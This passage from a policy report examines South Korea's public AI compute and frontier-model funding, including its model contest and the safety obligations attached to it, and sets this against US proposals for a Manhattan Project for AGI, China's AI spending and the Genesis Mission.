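| 6,376 of those bought in 2026 (66%) | National AI projects, companies, universities and research institutes |
| 3,328 of those bought in 2026 (34%) | The three cloud companies, for their own paid services |
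| 15,000 in the national centre | Start-ups, smaller companies, universities and research institutes, with no fixed shares |
| At least 8,000 for science | Researchers who use AI in fields such as drug discovery and nuclear fusion |

The last row comes from the Ministry of Science and ICT's *K-문샷 추진전략* (2026) and may overlap with other rows, since it draws partly on the ministry's general purchases. Smaller allocations have even less to do with AGI. Of the 520 GPUs the government assigned to new projects in 2026, 512 went to AI for All and eight to a legal search service, according to Herald Business' *Gov't to allocate 520 GPUs to new AI projects*.

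GPUs are general-purpose equipment, so the same rack can train a frontier model and later answer questions about passports. An AGI programme needs compute, but compute is poor evidence that such a programme exists. The number of GPUs one team can use at once, and for how long, is better evidence. Ten thousand GPUs in one cluster for six months could support a serious attempt at a frontier model, while the same number shared among 200 laboratories would support 200 useful projects, none large enough to be such an attempt.

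None of these Korean allocations specifies a share for safety research. The institutes and universities can presumably apply for time to do such work, but they will compete with everyone else. One of the 140 racks would be 0.7% of the 2027 order, and its 72 GPUs would be enough for many experiments on existing models. Britain's priority access for its safety institute helps, but without a fixed share it is hard to tell how much computing the institute actually gets.

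### Old chips, idle chips and a single supplier

The most common objection to buying GPUs is that they become outdated quickly. In February 2025 the Korean ministries were pricing H100s, and the order for 2027 is for chips two generations newer. A frontier project needs the newest machines, so its racks may be competitive for only two or three years. Supporters usually reply, correctly, that old GPUs can still be used to run finished models and for university research, but a ministry that plans to use them that way should not pay the highest price for early delivery. It could rent GPUs for short projects, as it does for AI for All, and leave the owner with the outdated machines.

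GPUs can also stand idle. The Budget Office questions how the ministry will allocate them, whether they will match what researchers and companies need, and who will cover rising electricity bills. The government can point to a real shortage, since most Korean AI start-ups had access to only a few hundred GPUs in 2025, according to an industry source quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily. But a start-up that needs 200 GPUs for a month may not have the engineers or data to use 2,000. The ministry could settle much of this argument by publishing how many hours each machine is used.

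Dependence on one supplier is harder to fix. Every GPU in the 2026 purchase comes from Nvidia. Digital Today reports that Bae expected the Vera Rubins to arrive late and planned to ask Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to give South Korea priority. A government in that position can't bargain very hard over the price. No Korean chip could replace Nvidia's for training a frontier model in 2027, so South Korea can't cancel the order without ending the project. It does have some leverage, because Nvidia needs Korean memory almost as badly as South Korea needs GPUs. That helps in negotiating deliveries, but it doesn't help the Korean NPU companies, which still need buyers for their chips.

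## State-backed frontier models and national AGI laboratories

South Korea's 2027 budget includes 10,080 GPUs, but someone also has to train a model on them. A government that wants its own advanced AI can pay researchers through long-term grants, run a public laboratory, or buy a stake in a company that trains a model. Since January 2025 South Korea has promised all three: an AGI research programme worth about 1 trillion won, a "national superintelligence institute", and a 4.7 trillion won investment in a frontier model. Only the investment seems to have received money on the promised scale.

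### Who owns the model and who loses the money

A university or institute that receives a research grant usually owns the resulting patents and software, and anyone can read the papers. If the research fails, the state loses only the grant. In a public laboratory, the state owns the model and the equipment and pays for any failure. It also employs the staff, so closing a laboratory that achieves nothing is much harder than ending a grant.

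When the state takes an equity stake, it owns part of the company, and the company owns the model. Suppose the state invests 4.7 trillion won and private investors put in the same amount. If the company fails and sells all its assets, including its used GPUs, for 2 trillion, each side gets back 1 trillion and loses 3.7 trillion. But the state may agree to absorb losses first, as it does in part of the National Growth Fund. It would then lose all 4.7 trillion, and the private investors would lose only 2.7 trillion. The risk to taxpayers is therefore hard to judge until the terms of the stake are public.

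### The AGI research programme

The science ministry announced the research programme on 13 January 2025, as 박 reported for the news site My Daily, a month before the national AI plan repeated the figure. In April the joint ministries (관계부처 합동) said that officials had picked the programme for a preliminary feasibility study and were requesting 931.3 billion won for 2026 to 2032. They wanted to develop core technology for AGI that can understand, learn or carry out any intellectual task a person can do. That goal is far more ambitious than the 2024 target of matching the top half of skilled adults, but the request averages only 133 billion won a year.

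It is unclear whether the programme ever began, since no approval, start date or separate budget line seems to have become public by December 2026. *예타 사라진 대형 R&D 사업…제대로 안착할까* (정, 2026) reports that the government abolished this type of feasibility study for research programmes early that year. A new staged review covers projects that build something large, and the first five candidates include an aircraft engine and a radar system that tracks objects in space. A programme of pure research would not have to be on that list, so the AGI programme's absence is only weak evidence that it never began. The ministry may have divided the AGI work among smaller programmes, or dropped it.

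The 2026 budget proposal included some money for AGI. Asia Business Daily's *[Lee Administration's First Budget] Record-High 10.1 Trillion Won for AI* lists 60 billion won for research infrastructure, including company-led "AGI readiness projects" and support centres for specialised AI. Even if all of it went to AGI, it would be less than half of what the research programme needed in an average year. The proposal also included 2.3 trillion won for AI research in general, with AGI and low-power AI among the priorities, according to Asia Business Daily's *Increased by 19.3% from This Year, Reaching a Record-High Scale*. Because that total covers all AI research, the amount for AGI is unclear.

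### The public laboratories

South Korea already has a public laboratory that works on AGI. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) told the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, in January 2026 that it planned to develop an AI agent that has a body and keeps learning by itself. According to ZDNet Korea's *배 부총리 "ETRI 미래 AGI 연구한다면, 더 높은 목표 설정해야* (2026), Bae asked how ETRI defined AGI and suggested a harder goal, such as a successor to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

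The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, compared the plan with ETRI's digital telephone exchange of the 1980s and its work on mobile phones in the 1990s, which had changed industries. He doubted that a public institute could keep up with companies whose survival depended on AI. ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, largely agreed. He thought ETRI would find it hard to lead in AI models but could be the best in the world at applying AI.

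A month later, the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) recommended a new laboratory anyway. It argued that Korean institutes, companies and universities were each running their own small AGI projects, and that the country needed one independent body with long-term funding and the best researchers. It wanted the science ministry to plan a "national superintelligence institute" by mid-2026 and found the institute by the end of the year. The plan was supposed to cover staffing, funding and independence, which would have addressed the earlier complaint that a national AGI institute had no settled structure or cost (Asia Business Daily, 2025).

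There was no public sign by early December 2026 that the superintelligence institute had opened. The National AI Institute, which is easily confused with it, had a budget of 40 billion won for 2026 and was due to open in Daejeon that June, according to ZDNet Korea's *국가AI연구소 6월 대전 개소…'AI 연구동료' 시범운영* (2026). The National AI Institute's first job is to test an "AI research colleague" that helps scientists design experiments and interpret the results. This matches a different item in the committee's plan, an institute for using AI in science rather than for building AGI.

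A new institute could pay better than ETRI and start with fewer entrenched habits, but it would still compete with LG and SK for the same small group of researchers. Ryu's doubts about ETRI also apply to a new institute, at least if its job is to build the best model. A public laboratory makes more sense for work that companies neglect, such as methods that may take ten years to produce results.

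### A contest between companies

The government's main attempt to build Korean models has been a contest that began in 2025 as "World Best LLM" and later became the independent AI foundation model project. The joint ministries planned to support up to five teams for up to three years, dropping weaker ones during that time. Four-fifths of the 193.6 billion won planned for 2025 was for renting GPUs. The rest was mostly for training data, with some for recruiting researchers from abroad. Small companies and teams that published their models would pay a smaller share of the cost.

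The companies keep their models, so the contest resembles a grant provided mostly as computing time. Each round is scored out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), 35 for the opinion of outside experts and 25 for users' ratings.

| Date | What happened | Teams left |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Start with LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI | 5 |
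| January 2026 | Naver Cloud and NC AI leave | 3 |
| Early 2026 | Motif Technologies joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Motif leaves | 3 |
| By February 2027 | One more team is due to leave | 2 |

The ministry had intended to drop only one team in January, according to 박's *독자 AI 1차 결과…네이버·NC 탈락, 정예팀 새로 모집*. 박's *‘국가대표 AI’ 1차 심사 탈락팀은 “네이버·NC AI* reports that Naver had enough points to stay, but it was eliminated because it had used weights (a model's learned numbers) and an encoder (a component that turns input into numbers) from the Chinese model Qwen. Under the ministry's rule, quoted in ZDNet Korea's *LG AI연구원·SK텔레콤·업스테이지, 'K-AI' 1차 평가 통과* (2026), a team must design the model, build its data and train it from scratch, and may not simply adjust a foreign model. Officials took independence seriously enough to give up one of the four best teams for it.

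In the second round, Motif's model had the highest score of the four, 47, on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but the team lost because its model did worse on usefulness, according to 경향신문's *독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 ‘3파전’*. First and last place were only 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 with the experts and 5 with the users. Some people suspected teams of tuning their models to the tests. The journalist 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*, reports that the ministry asked Artificial Analysis about this, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

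Between January and August, the best Korean model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 32 to 47, while the world's best score rose from 51, set by GPT-5.2, to 63. This narrowed the gap from 19 points to 16, according to 이, in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. The government presented this as a success of the project, but the model that scored 47 came from Motif, the team it had just eliminated. Counting only each company's best model, Motif's was also among the world's top ten, which is roughly what the ministry had wanted to achieve by the end of 2026.

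The three remaining teams' models have different strengths. Upstage's model can take in up to a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, and the company has worked with FuriosaAI to run it on Korean NPUs. SK Telecom's model reached the gold-medal standard on problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. LG's model is the largest in the country, at 750 billion parameters, and ranked ninth in the world for avoiding invented facts, according to 오마이뉴스's *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*.

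Each team gets about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs in the second half of 2026. 안 quotes an official who values them at about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion in total. The contest has produced a lot of progress for that money. It also divides the GPUs among rivals with the same goal, and none of them has enough for a frontier model.

### The 4.7 trillion won project

The frontier project is meant to end this division. The government wants to choose one lead developer and give it the GPUs, data and researchers. Reuters reports that the ministry planned to open a tender once parliament had passed the 2027 budget, perhaps choose a winner in February, and start work in March. Single companies, consortiums and companies created for the purpose may apply. The state would invest through the new Future Response Fund, according to Financial News' *Government to Invest KRW 4.7 Trillion in Developing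 'Global Frontier AI'* (2026), and private investors would have to add matching money. The Korea Times reports that Ryu wants the state to buy shares so that the public eventually gets part of the returns.

Most of the state's contribution is the 3.85 trillion won for Vera Rubin GPUs. By the science ministry's conversion between chip generations, they should provide about twenty times the computing power one contest team has now. Another 25 billion won is for people, and 800 billion is for roughly 1 trillion tokens of high-quality training data, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The data would cost about 0.8 won per token. Developers train large models on more than ten times as many tokens, so the money must be for material they can't easily collect from the web.

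The contest will continue, and its two finalists are still due to get 1,000 GPUs each throughout 2027. They can either join the frontier project or adapt their models to particular industries. According to Reuters, the ministry will pick the finalists in February 2027, the same month it may choose the frontier developer. Companies may therefore have to decide whether to apply for the frontier project before they know whether they are finalists. Ryu had earlier expected the finalists to be chosen by the end of 2026.

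Officials have described the target in different ways. In July, Bae told President Lee Jae-myung that about 10,000 GPUs would be enough to build a model on the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to 오마이뉴스's *배경훈 "GPU 1만 장 지원하면 우리도 '미토스급' AI 만든다*. In October, The Korea Times described the aim as a model that could compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. Those models usually trail the best American ones by some months, so a developer could meet the October target but miss the July one.

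Parliament also had trouble finding out who had decided what. At a hearing on 6 October, five weeks after the cabinet had approved the money, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha demanded the records of the meetings behind the project. Bae answered that he had proposed it himself and discussed it with the presidential office and the budget authorities. He added that the project was still at the "ideation" stage and that officials hadn't written up some of the minutes, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*. A week after the hearing, 유 (2026), in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, complained that companies still didn't know how the government would choose them or what they would gain by joining.

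The budget of 2 December 2026 has no separate public line for the project. *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year*, in The Korea Times, reports 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and training people, which suggests that lawmakers kept nearly all of the money. The state can now invest, but it still has to find a developer and private investors.

Concentrating the GPUs is the right decision if the aim is a frontier model, because three teams with 3,000 GPUs each would finish late. The risk is that the ministry chooses the wrong team. Motif wasn't among the original five teams, but it joined through a second-chance round and had the best score on the Artificial Analysis index within months. The ministry would have missed it in a tender in early 2025. The government could reduce this risk by paying the lead developer in stages and letting other teams compete to replace it after a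 year, although every change of team would cause delays.

### How Europe, Britain and Japan do it

The European Commission's Large AI Grand Challenge, decided in 2024, resembles the Korean contest on a smaller scale. Four start-ups each won €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours on public supercomputers, and had to publish either their models or their research findings. One winner, the Latvian company Tilde, released a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages in 2025. A Korean contest team now gets more than twice as many GPU-hours in six months, and on newer chips. But unlike a shareholding, the European design makes clear what the public gets for its money.

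Britain set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 with up to £500 million, about a fifth of the Korean investment. The unit funds promising companies and shared resources. An early project collected data on how drugs attach to proteins, which any developer of AI for medicine would want. Britain can profit from such investments without having the world's best model, but they would help little if American companies stopped serving British customers.

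Japan's plan is closer to South Korea's frontier project. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government wanted to provide about 1 trillion yen over five years for a new company, backed by SoftBank and others, to develop a domestic model. That is more than South Korea has approved, but spread over a longer period.

### The argument for a sovereign model

Bae says South Korea needs its own frontier model to avoid becoming subordinate to other countries, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry to inject $3.5 bil. to develop frontier AI model*. The full argument has four premises:

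1. Foreign governments or companies may cut off access to their best models.
2. A Korean model would remove that risk.
3. South Korea can afford a model that is good enough.
4. Models that anyone can download are not an adequate substitute.

The first premise became much more plausible in 2026. In April, Anthropic presented Claude Mythos as a model that could find software flaws and plan intrusions at an expert's level. The US government restricted its export and by July had only partly lifted the restriction, 오마이뉴스 reports. President Lee compared relying on such a model to having your front gate guarded by someone else who might get annoyed, throw it open and leave. There is good reason not to panic about office chatbots, since the restriction was arguably short and covered an exceptionally dangerous model, and American companies want to sell to Korean customers. The risk is more serious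 for a bank or power company that needs the model during a cyberattack, when a few weeks without access could be very expensive.

A Korean model would still depend on Nvidia chips, which the United States can also restrict, but this is less bad than depending on a foreign model. A foreign company can switch off access to its model in an afternoon, whereas GPUs already in a Korean data centre would keep working. If deliveries stopped, South Korea could run its existing model for years while it looked for other chips. The second premise is therefore too strong as it stands, but a domestic model would make any loss gradual rather than sudden.

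It is less certain that South Korea can afford a good enough model. Bae complained in May, according to Money Today, that the government's entire AI budget was about the same as one large American technology company's investment. The budget was actually far smaller. The 2026 budget of 9.9 trillion won was worth about $7 billion, while Amazon alone had invested more than $100 billion in the previous year. There is some reason for optimism, because the contest teams got within 16 points of the best model with fewer than 800 GPUs each. But the best Korean model in August still scored below the best American one in January. If the index stayed comparable, South Korea was more than seven months behind, and its rivals will keep improving their models while it installs the new GPUs.

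"Good enough" also depends on the job. A model that handles tax questions can be a year old, but one that defends computer networks has to keep up with whatever attackers are using.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it locally, and no foreign government can take the copy back. These models are also fairly close to the best closed ones. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated on 3 December that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If South Korea spends 4.7 trillion won and only matches the leading Chinese open models, its model will be no more capable than ones it could have downloaded for free.

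Supporters can reply that Chinese companies may stop publishing their best models, and that nobody can yet inspect a large model well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. A spy agency therefore shouldn't run its networks on a model from a rival state. If South Korea relied on downloaded models, it would also lose the engineers who know how to train large ones, and couldn't easily replace them if the downloads stopped.

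These are good reasons to keep training models in South Korea, but they don't show that a Korean model has to be at the frontier. The contest already keeps several teams in practice for a small fraction of the money. For most hospitals, schools and offices, an open model with further training on Korean data would be enough. The case for spending 4.7 trillion won rests mainly on security work, where a delay of six months matters and trust matters even more. So the project should aim to beat the open models at security, and the October target is too low.

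### What safety duties come with the money

The publicly announced terms of the frontier project cover funding, chips, data and eligibility, but don't require the model to pass a safety test before release. The contest was not much stricter. Experts gave LG credit for managing its model's risks, but the published scoring has no minimum standard for safety, so a team could in principle make up for weak safeguards with better performance in mathematics.

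The strategy committee recommended a system for continuously checking South Korea's own models, due by the end of 2026. Alongside it, the committee recommended a centre where companies would share information about attacks on AI, so the checks will probably look for security flaws first. The checks could still find serious problems, and tests for dangerous abilities would be easy to add.

South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. They must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, monitor safety incidents and report to the science ministry. The contest teams are probably below this threshold. If each B200 does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, a thousand would do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ in six months, roughly a sixth of the threshold. The frontier project would easily exceed it. If each chip ran at twice that speed,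 10,000 Vera Rubins would reach the threshold in about two months.

Even then, the Act relies on developers to assess their own models and doesn't require an outside test before release. A company that ignores an order to correct a violation faces a fine of at most 30 million won, about $22,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The science ministry would also have conflicting interests, because it enforces the Act but also proposed the frontier project, pays for it and would want it to succeed.

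The investment contract could do much more than the fine. The ministry could hold back part of the money until the national AI safety institute has tested the model, and give the institute the right to publish its results. It could also require the company to stop training if the model showed certain dangerous abilities. These conditions would be easiest to impose before the tender, while companies still want to be chosen. Once most of the money is in one company, a minister who delays the model's release will reduce the value of the state's own shares.

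The ministry also needs to decide early how to secure the weights. A model with 750 billion parameters, like LG's, takes up about 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so a thief could carry it out on a portable drive. The contest has encouraged teams to publish their weights, which is reasonable for models that many foreign ones already surpass. But publishing a Korean model on the level of Claude Mythos would give criminal groups a tool that the United States considered too dangerous to export freely. It would also give away what the state's shares are supposed to pay for. The ministry would have to keep such a model closed and pay for guards, access controls and secure hardware, none of which has its own line in the 4.7 trillion won budget.

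## The case for a national race to AGI

South Korea wants a frontier model mainly so that no foreign government can cut off its access to one. Some influential Americans are far more ambitious and want to use public money to beat China to AGI. They argue that AGI is only a few years away, that China is already trying to build it, and that the first country to succeed will gain an advantage lasting decades. Because public money could decide who gets there first, they say, Washington should fund a crash programme devoted to that single goal, putting speed ahead of cost.

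The best-known official case for a race comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, named after the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. All 12 commissioners approved the report. They wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence purchasing. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others, so a chip company might have to make its commercial customers wait.

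The commission did not say how much money the programme should get. It defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first part could describe human-level AI and the second something close to superintelligence, and a programme might reach one years before the other.

In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, published a memo to the president titled *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. The memo proposes several "moonshots" at once, including a large cluster of AI computers on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge. A steering committee of scientists would report directly to the president for six months. An infrastructure bank would lend to large projects, guarantee their loans and buy stakes in them.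 According to the memo, these measures could secure the United States "dominance for the next century".

### How soon

The think tank expected "the next level of AGI" to arrive in 2025, partly because of a prediction by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and has an interest in making such predictions. Almost two years later, the evidence that AGI is near is much stronger. AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was proved with AI assistance in November 2026.

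Forecasters have also shortened their timelines. At the start of 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, as he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious, giving a median estimate of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). But Erdil also sees a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (a rapid series of improvements in which AI builds better AI) produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

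Today's models still have surprising gaps in their abilities. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for chance. A model that can prove a famous theorem may therefore be bad at deciding which experiment is worth running, and a system that runs its own research needs both skills.

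A one-in-five chance of AGI within about two years is still enough for a government to prepare, but whether it should start a crash programme is much less clear. If Patel is right, companies that already have the chips and researchers will probably reach AGI before a new public project has finished its first data centre. Erdil's median would leave time for ordinary basic research without a rush. A crash programme makes most sense if AGI is perhaps five to ten years away, but nobody can know whether it is.

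### Would the lead last?

The best reason to expect a lasting lead is that AGI could speed up AI research. Suppose the United States gets AGI six months before China, and that it makes research five times faster. By the time China gets AGI, the United States has made further progress that would have taken two and a half years at the old pace. If China's research then speeds up equally, China is still only six months behind, but the gap in ability is much wider than before. The United States could use those six months to break into China's computers or build weapons China can't match.

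Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued from history, telling Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He was then advising the head of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military, so he was not neutral. There is some truth in his argument, but the atomic bomb is a poor example of a lasting lead, because the Soviet Union tested its own four years after the Americans, with help from spies.

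Followers can copy AI even faster. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one, which costs far less than discovering how to produce those answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Raschka calculates that the best Chinese open model is about three months behind the best public closed ones. If a company sold access to a breakthrough that American taxpayers had funded, those taxpayers might also have paid for part of China's next model.

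Supporters of a race can reply that the government should keep its strongest models secret, since nobody can distil a model they can't use. The think tank wants mandatory security standards and protection for model weights. American companies also have unreleased models stronger than their public ones, so the true lead is probably longer than three months. But secrecy deprives the developer of the revenue that pays for the next model and makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the model is safe.

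Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejects the idea of a decisive breakthrough. He argues in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) that the advantage will go to the country that spreads AI most effectively through its research and production. On this view, training engineers and connecting universities with factories matters more than having the best model for a few months. This fits earlier technologies well, since a country could invent a better engine and gain little if few of its factories used it. It would apply less well to an AI that could do the engineers' work itself.

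Another danger is sabotage. The think tank wants the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that are turned against the United States. Chinese planners could prepare the same options, and the more convinced they are that an American lead would last a century, the more reason they have to attack before it begins. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes this case against a Manhattan Project for AGI. It appeared two months after the think tank that Schmidt chairs proposed several such projects.

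Sabotage would be risky for China too. A missile strike on an American data centre could start a nuclear war, and a cyberattack might delay the project by only a few weeks. China would also need to know how close the project was to success. But a government that announces a crash programme and promises a century of dominance makes the threat look more certain than a company that releases a slightly better chatbot every few months.

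### What China pays for

The think tank cites two Chinese "national programs" that openly aim at AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Both are serious research institutes, but two institutes are weak evidence of a crash programme. China's largest public programmes focus on using AI and making chips.

China's most important AI policy is AI Plus, which its cabinet, the State Council, set out in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. Its main targets are over 70% penetration of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Ministries, provinces and companies pay for it through many schemes, so it has no single budget to compare with an American one.

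The chip money is easier to trace. In 2024 China set up the third round of its national semiconductor fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In early 2025 it added a national fund of about 60 billion yuan to invest in AI companies. Cities add their own support, as Beijing did with its *tongyong* AI measures of 2023. The municipal government gives companies in a technology park outside the city free computing worth tens of millions of dollars, according to a summary of a New York Times article on the Greek site Enikos.

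Many observers conclude that Beijing cares more about wide use than about AGI. VandeHei (2026) writes in *Inside China's mind on AI* that China wants AI that officials can monitor and steer at every level of the economy. Enikos links this to a shrinking and ageing population, since robots could take over work as people retire, and digital copies of city specialists could treat patients in poor villages. In *Two Loops* (2026), researchers at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also focus on use. Cheap open models help Chinese factories, logistics companies and robot makers adopt AI, which the researchers think reinforces China's dominance in manufacturing. This danger is very different from the one the commission described in 2024.

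Some Chinese companies do want AGI. 오마이뉴스 reports that Zhipu is raising $5 billion for its next base model, a system that would train itself, and more computing power, and that its founder, Tang Jie, thinks debates about safety may remain superficial until someone has built AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". The essay judges that Chinese companies are beginning to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

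The evidence indicates that most of the Chinese state's AI money goes to chips and the wide use of AI, while several Chinese companies pursue AGI with private money and some public help. This is only partly reassuring, because a state-funded chip that runs a factory robot's software can later help train an AGI. China is a real rival, but a US Manhattan Project for AGI would not be a response to a Chinese one.

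Supporters of a race also tend to exaggerate some Chinese strengths. The think tank compares China's 8,950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022 with America's 4,439, and treats the difference as capacity for AI. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, points out that Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of the country's electricity, and that power is useless for AI without advanced chips and memory, which China lacks. Qian also doubts that China has an advantage in talent. Of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Extra electricity lets China run less efficient chips, but it seems unlikely to turn a lag of several months into a lead.

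### Whose money decides

In 1944, its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP, a share equal to roughly $120 billion today. Private investors put more than twice as much, $285 billion, into American AI in 2025, according to Enikos. The government had to pay for the atomic bomb because no company would have built one to sell, whereas AI companies expect customers to pay for what they build.

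China's government plays a larger role. Enikos cites an estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of less than $8 billion a year. In 2025 the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more, but many of these promises are for loans, and part of the money will go to companies that use AI but don't develop it. The government is spending heavily because private investors in China spend far less than American ones.

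Adding American public money to total spending is therefore unlikely to decide the race. The think tank argued that several moonshots were affordable because AGI "is not a pure hardware game". That argument is less convincing now that the leading companies compete for chips and power on an enormous scale, and the memo itself includes a proposal for a bank to finance the infrastructure.

The government could make more difference with things that companies can't buy. It can approve power lines quickly, offer military land, help protect laboratories from foreign spies and decide which chips leave the country. A DX rating, for example, costs the government almost nothing but could get a project its chips months earlier. In a global shortage, though, another buyer gets its chips later, and that buyer could easily be another American AI company. The rating helps the country only if officials choose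 the right project.

The commission itself seems to have shifted towards such measures. According to Radio Free Asia, its 2026 report asks Congress to require independent safety assessments before critical infrastructure uses Chinese open-weight models. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to show that the sales don't take manufacturing capacity away from American buyers. The summary of the 30 recommendations does not mention a new Manhattan Project, and Congress does not seem to have funded one as of December 2026.

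### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing to an American crash programme. The White House compared its scope to the Manhattan Project's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration touts Genesis Mission to try and win the AI race*. A federal website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, calls it the nation's flagship initiative under the heading "America is in a race for Super Intelligence". But the mission mainly pays scientists to use AI, and none of its published goals is to build AGI.

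The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that grew out of the Manhattan Project, is building a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. Other agencies contribute data, grants and laboratories. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026) lists many challenges in which more than 15 agencies take part. They include finding the causes of childhood cancers, planning the electricity grid, designing nuclear weapon components faster, searching 150 petabytes of space data and building a useful quantum computer. Another is to improve AI chips, which could help someone else build AGI.

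Newspapers have sometimes confused the mission's different sums. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) links the $5 billion to 278 research projects, which officials chose from more than 5,000 applications. But the projects draw on just over $250 million of Energy Department money, about a twentieth of that figure, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *White House science vision puts individuals before institutions* (2026).

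| Money | Amount | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal commitments to the mission | Over $5 billion | Announced in July, from many agencies |
| Energy Department money for 278 projects | Over $250 million | Projects selected, contracts still to come |
| Pentagon contribution | Over $200 million for 2026, over $1.3 billion for 2027 | "On track", according to the Pentagon |
| Partners' contributions | Over $800 million | Promised in July, possibly including free use of products |

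The largest of the 278 projects gets $60 million over three years to help deliver and run nuclear power stations. The others average about $700,000 each, enough to pay for a few researchers but far too little to train a frontier model. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. The grants were not final in July. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) notes that the department can still withdraw a selection during negotiations.

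Contributions from partners are hard to value. Google promised $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, which pay for use of its models. These are worth $40 million to a laboratory that would have bought them anyway, but they cost Google less. In October, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies made new commitments of more than $1 billion, according to 72news.ru's *Белый дом объявил о более чем 1 млрд долларов для миссии Genesis* (2026), a Russian summary of an Axios report.

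Much of the federal money isn't new either. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told lawmakers that it would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The president also asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion for 2027. That would remove $4.8 billion in one year, almost as much as the whole Genesis announcement. Congress could refuse, and Genesis might use some of the remaining money better than the old grants did. But a government that believed research funding would decide a race to AGI would be unlikely to propose halving the budget of the agency that funded much of the early work on AI.

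Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff at the White House science office, told Liu that Genesis is useful but can't replace the NSF, since future advances in AI may come from biologists, mathematicians or cognitive scientists. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, answers the broader criticism by pointing to China and warning of a "strategic surprise", in which a rival makes a discovery the United States can't recover from. That danger is a good reason to fund science, but a weaker one for moving money between science agencies.

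Genesis is more like AI Plus than the Manhattan Project, because it too aims to spread AI that companies have already built. If Ding is right about how countries benefit from technology, spreading AI is a better use of public money than racing to AGI. But the United States still lacks the programme that the commission asked for. Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" of October 2026 is a committee for coordinating policy, according to Mundo Now's *Trump Creates New Federal Force for Superintelligence* (2026), so it doesn't fill the gap.

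### How a proposal becomes a fact abroad

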